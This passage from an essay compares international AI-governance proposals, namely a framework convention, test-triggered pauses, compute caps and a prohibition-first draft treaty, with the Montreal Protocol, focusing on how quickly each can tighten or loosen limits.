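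Under the new policy, Anthropic also promised to disclose more, through regular risk reports and published safety plans, but it dropped the commitment that might have been the most burdensome. The company still chose to pause some of its riskier training in August, though no policy required it to. A party to the Montreal Protocol cannot change its own limits unilaterally.

### Scientific panels without a treaty

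Some authors propose the ozone panels as a model for AI. Two efforts already summarise the science of AI for governments: the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 with 40 members and a mandate to report every year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers see both as particularly promising.

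A yearly report would come out four times as often as an ozone assessment, but if the AI time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon would still grow eightfold between editions. An annual panel would have to publish short updates whenever a result changed its assessment, as the safety report began to do in late 2025.

Even if the AI reports came out more often, they would not feed into a treaty, as the ozone panels' reports did. The governments that receive them have no shared limits to adjust. The UN panel's mandate requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive", and the safety report makes no policy recommendations either. The ozone panels also answered narrow questions, such as how fast industry could switch to other gases, while the UN panel has to cover AI's benefits, risks and effects in general.

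### A framework convention with later protocols

Several authors have drafted or sketched the missing treaty, and they handle the timing problem very differently. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, proposes the method that produced the Montreal Protocol. States would first agree on a *framework convention* with general duties and a permanent conference, then write specific limits into protocols as knowledge improved. A vague first step is easier for rivals to sign, and it avoids fixing detailed rules before anyone can describe the technology's dangers well. Avoiding early detail matters a great deal because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend.

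The design assumes that years can safely pass between the convention and the first effective protocol. Villalobos and Maas doubt this themselves, since the risks from AI may be more immediate or harder to repair than those from climate change. They note that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement came into force 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention did, and that two protocols on biodiversity followed their convention by 10 and 21 years. For the Montreal Protocol, the gap was only four months.

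The four-month figure makes the ozone case look faster than it was, because the Vienna Convention took three and a half years to come into force and governments negotiated the Protocol in the meantime. Counting from the adoption of each parent convention, binding limits took three years and nine months to come into force for ozone and nearly 13 years for Kyoto. The ozone limits still came much faster than the others, but they took close to a full cycle of the ozone panels. At the recent pace, the AI time horizon would double about 11 times in that period.

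To shorten the wait, Villalobos and Maas propose what they call a hybrid convention, with firm prohibitions wherever states already agree, some means of checking compliance from the start, and a list of protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. It could also make access to other members' markets conditional on meeting its standards. These changes would help, but they would make the convention less vague and therefore harder to sign. They also would not resolve the disagreements between states. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's point that states choose a framework convention when they are deadlocked, and the deadlock is still there when they come to write the protocols.

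### A pause that tests would trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which limits depend on test results. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit each model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud companies would have to report how much computing power their customers used, so that nobody could cross the threshold unnoticed.

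Because the response is agreed beforehand, this approach could be much faster than the Montreal procedure. It depends on tests revealing a dangerous ability before that ability does damage. Scholefield and colleagues largely concede that such tests are unreliable. They call model evaluation an immature science and cite the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

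The meaning of a test result depends on how closely the test resembles the harm. The AI policy researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model which cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. If the test is a simulated break-in that closely resembles a real one, success is worrying but failure proves little. Righetti wants harder tests whose results would convince politicians, such as a trial of whether novices can make a pathogen with AI help. The biology trial of 2025 was of roughly this kind, and its results appeared six months after the last session. A test good enough to justify stopping a company's training run may therefore take longer than the run itself.

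The proposal also leaves the burden of proof unsettled. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but it obliges states to order a pause only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. On present evidence, the institutes would be unable to reach either conclusion for most models. Pausing training whenever they are unsure would come close to a ban, but letting it continue would let undetected dangers through.

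The institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. Each state would then rely on a rival's institute to report a danger that would halt the rival's leading company. Mutual recognition rules and international inspections could reduce this problem, but the treaty would work only if governments believed one another's test results.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed moving the check earlier by requiring developers to have a *safety case* before starting a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product's risks stay below a limit set by the regulator. Nuclear engineers already work this way. The US regulator's goal for a new reactor is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, which engineers estimate from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

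OpenAI's timing suits the incidents of 2026, most of which happened before any release. But a model can't be tested before it exists, so a safety case made that early has to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities or on evidence that the company could contain it whatever its abilities. Containment is the stronger basis, because engineers can test it by attacking their own systems before the run begins, as OpenAI did during its pause in September. No developer has failure data comparable to that for reactor parts, so a figure like one in 10,000 would be a guess for now.

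### A compute cap set in advance

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes setting a limit before any warning sign appears, so that the limit doesn't depend on a reliable warning. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and strictly regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. They would meet at least once a year to review the cap, and would regularly practise stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. An international agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

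Like halogens in the atmosphere, compute is measurable and close to the cause of the harm. The weakness is that its effect changes. A tonne of CFC-12 does about as much damage whatever year it reaches the stratosphere, but a given amount of compute buys a more capable model every year. If efficiency triples annually, the real limit after t years is

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

in terms of today's methods. It would be ten times as loose after 2.1 years. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the parties would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, and it would still drift threefold between one annual meeting and the next. Two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, which would hold the drift to about 20%.

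Miotti anticipates this and has the limits fall over time. He also ties lifting the cap to evidence of safety, which reverses the usual ratchet because the rules start strict and whoever wants to relax them bears the burden of proof. The starting figure is harder to defend. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for the level at which regulation should begin, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At a threefold gain per year, that range corresponds to more than eight years of progress, so the starting point could matter more than several rounds of annual revision.

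The cap would also apply to existing models. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is 20 times the limit. Since the treaty would prohibit possession and use as well as development, it would outlaw systems that many people already rely on. It could not remove copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

### Prohibition first and relaxation later

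The strictest design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models. A new international agency would have to approve any permitted run above 10²² FLOP. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities that the agency monitors.

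This tightening procedure is the fastest of any rule or draft described here. If delay would endanger security, the agency's Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approves it. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough, and no state has a veto.

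Limits on training compute would have to be tightened quickly because training methods keep improving. Sixteen H100 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year, then two years later the same chips, which nobody has to monitor, could train an equally capable model in 81 days. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, as well as large training runs. Without the research restrictions, the same compute limits would allow increasingly capable models, but including them would extend the treaty to universities and scientific publishing.

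The design assumes that the warning time in the timing condition could be zero. The drafters consider smaller first steps in the annotations but reject them, writing that they are "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late".

If they are wrong, the harm would be large and hard to reverse. The council could raise the compute limits by a simple majority and grant exemptions for uses such as medical technology by a two-thirds majority. Ending the prohibition would take an amendment, which any party could reject, including one that gained from holding back its rivals. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The draft also permits cyber sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence. A strike based on a false report could start a war, which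 is itself an irreversible harm, so the parties would need reliable evidence after all.

### The rules side by side

The table compares these texts with the Montreal Protocol. The times for the draft treaties come from their wording and assume that each treaty is already in force.

| Rule | Who measures | Who decides | Time for a change to bind | Can limits loosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Expert panels, atmospheric stations | Parties, by consensus or two-thirds vote | About 18 months from the finding, at best | Yes, slightly in 2018 |
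| Montreal amendment | The same | Parties, then each state by ratifying | 19 to 26 months after the decision, in past cases | Yes, by the same route |
| EU AI Act: compute threshold, high-risk list | Developers, Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3 to 6 months after adoption | Yes |
| EU AI Act: bans and deadlines | Commission, member states | Parliament and Council | About 8 months for the Omnibus | Yes, in 2026 |
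| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors, from 2028 | State legislature | Months to more than a year | Yes |
| White House Accord | Companies, outside auditors | Each company | No fixed time | Yes, at will |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | No fixed time | Yes, in 2026 |
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Bodies to be agreed | Parties, one protocol at a time | Years, in most past cases | Yes |
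| Conditional pause (Scholefield and colleagues) | National AI safety institutes | Institutes, then the state concerned | Possibly days | Yes, the institutes can revise the threshold |
| Compute cap (Miotti) | States, later an agency | Parties, later an agency | Up to a year between reviews | Yes, on evidence of safety |
| Prohibition first (If Anyone Builds It) | New agency | Director-General, then 15 states | Immediate | Yes, by council vote |

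Every rule in the table can be loosened, but the rules differ in how much effort that takes and in whether the strict or the loose option applies if nobody acts. The ozone treaty's 50% cut and the EU's high-risk duties were both due to start automatically, and stopping them required similar majorities. In the EU, that was a majority in Parliament and, in the Council, 55% of the states with 65% of the population. The ozone cut was kept and made larger, while the EU's duties were postponed. An automatic deadline protects a limit only if somebody uses the intervening years to prepare for it. Before the ozone deadline, the evidence for the limits became stronger and industry was able to comply, whereas the EU's technical standards were not ready.

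On paper, the draft treaties can tighten limits faster than the Montreal Protocol, but only after ratification. Governments negotiated the Protocol in nine months and brought it into force 15 months later, which was quick. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear weapons, with interruptions, for nine years, according to the annotations to the If Anyone Builds It draft. A Director-General who can tighten a limit overnight helps only governments that have joined before the warning comes, when the evidence for joining is weakest.
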